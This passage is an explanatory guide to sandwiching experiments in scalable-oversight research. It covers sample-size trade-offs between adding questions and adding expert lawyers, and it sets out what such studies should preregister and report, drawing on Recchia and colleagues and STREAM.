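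How the team should spend an extra $20,000 depends on what it wants to claim. Nineteen more overseers would hardly change the standard error of the overseers' lead over the model. Ninety more questions would reduce it from 2.0 to about 1.85 points.

Neither purchase improves the estimate of expert accuracy much. If lawyers average 90% and differ by 6 points, ten of them answering 60 questions each give a standard error of about 2.3 points. With U at 55% and overseers at 82.5%, this adds about 5 percentage points of uncertainty to the share of the gap closed. Ten more lawyers would reduce that to 4 points. A team whose main result is the share of the gap closed should therefore hire more lawyers, while a team that mainly wants to show that overseers beat deference should buy more questions.

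### What to preregister and report

To preregister a study, researchers publish their plan before collecting data, so that readers can see which decisions came later. Liu and colleagues did this, as did Recchia and colleagues. For the Prolific experiment, Recchia and colleagues decided in advance to exclude anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and to recruit replacements.

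Their plan also missed some problems. Some of the planned statistical models failed to produce usable estimates, so they also reported simpler models. In the Upwork study, they changed both the instructions and the pay between waves, so nobody can tell why the apparent harm from the research questions disappeared. They added the group without AI assistance after preregistering, so its results are exploratory.

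| | Preregister | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Number, entry rule, quiz cut-off, exclusions and replacements | Recruitment channel, numbers screened and excluded, quiz scores, likely sampling bias |
| Experts | Specialty, minimum qualifications, permitted tools | Number, qualifications, pay and measured accuracy |
| Questions | Number, source and assignment to conditions | When the authors wrote them, which ones the team dropped and why |
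| Conditions | Time limit, pay, instructions, model version and prompt | Time people actually took, differences between the human and AI tests |
| Pilot | Rule for continuing and maximum number of attempts | Results of every pilot, including failed ones |
| Analysis | Main comparison, statistical model and a simpler fallback | U, M and E with standard errors, and every change to the plan |

Several of the reporting items come from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, including the recruitment channel, sampling bias, time limits and differences between the human and AI tests. This detail is important because broad labels leave out a lot. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-technology papers describe the people who label their data, sorts recruitment into crowdsourcing, authors, other groups, mixtures and not reported. "Crowdsourcing" would describe the workers in the draft, but readers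 wouldn't know from that label whether anyone had tested the workers' knowledge of law.

*STREAM* also lets researchers who can't obtain a human baseline explain why and offer another way to interpret the model's score, such as a summary of expert opinion. That is sensible for a report on what a model can do, but in a sandwiching experiment the team has to measure U and E to show that the model's ability lay between those of the two groups.
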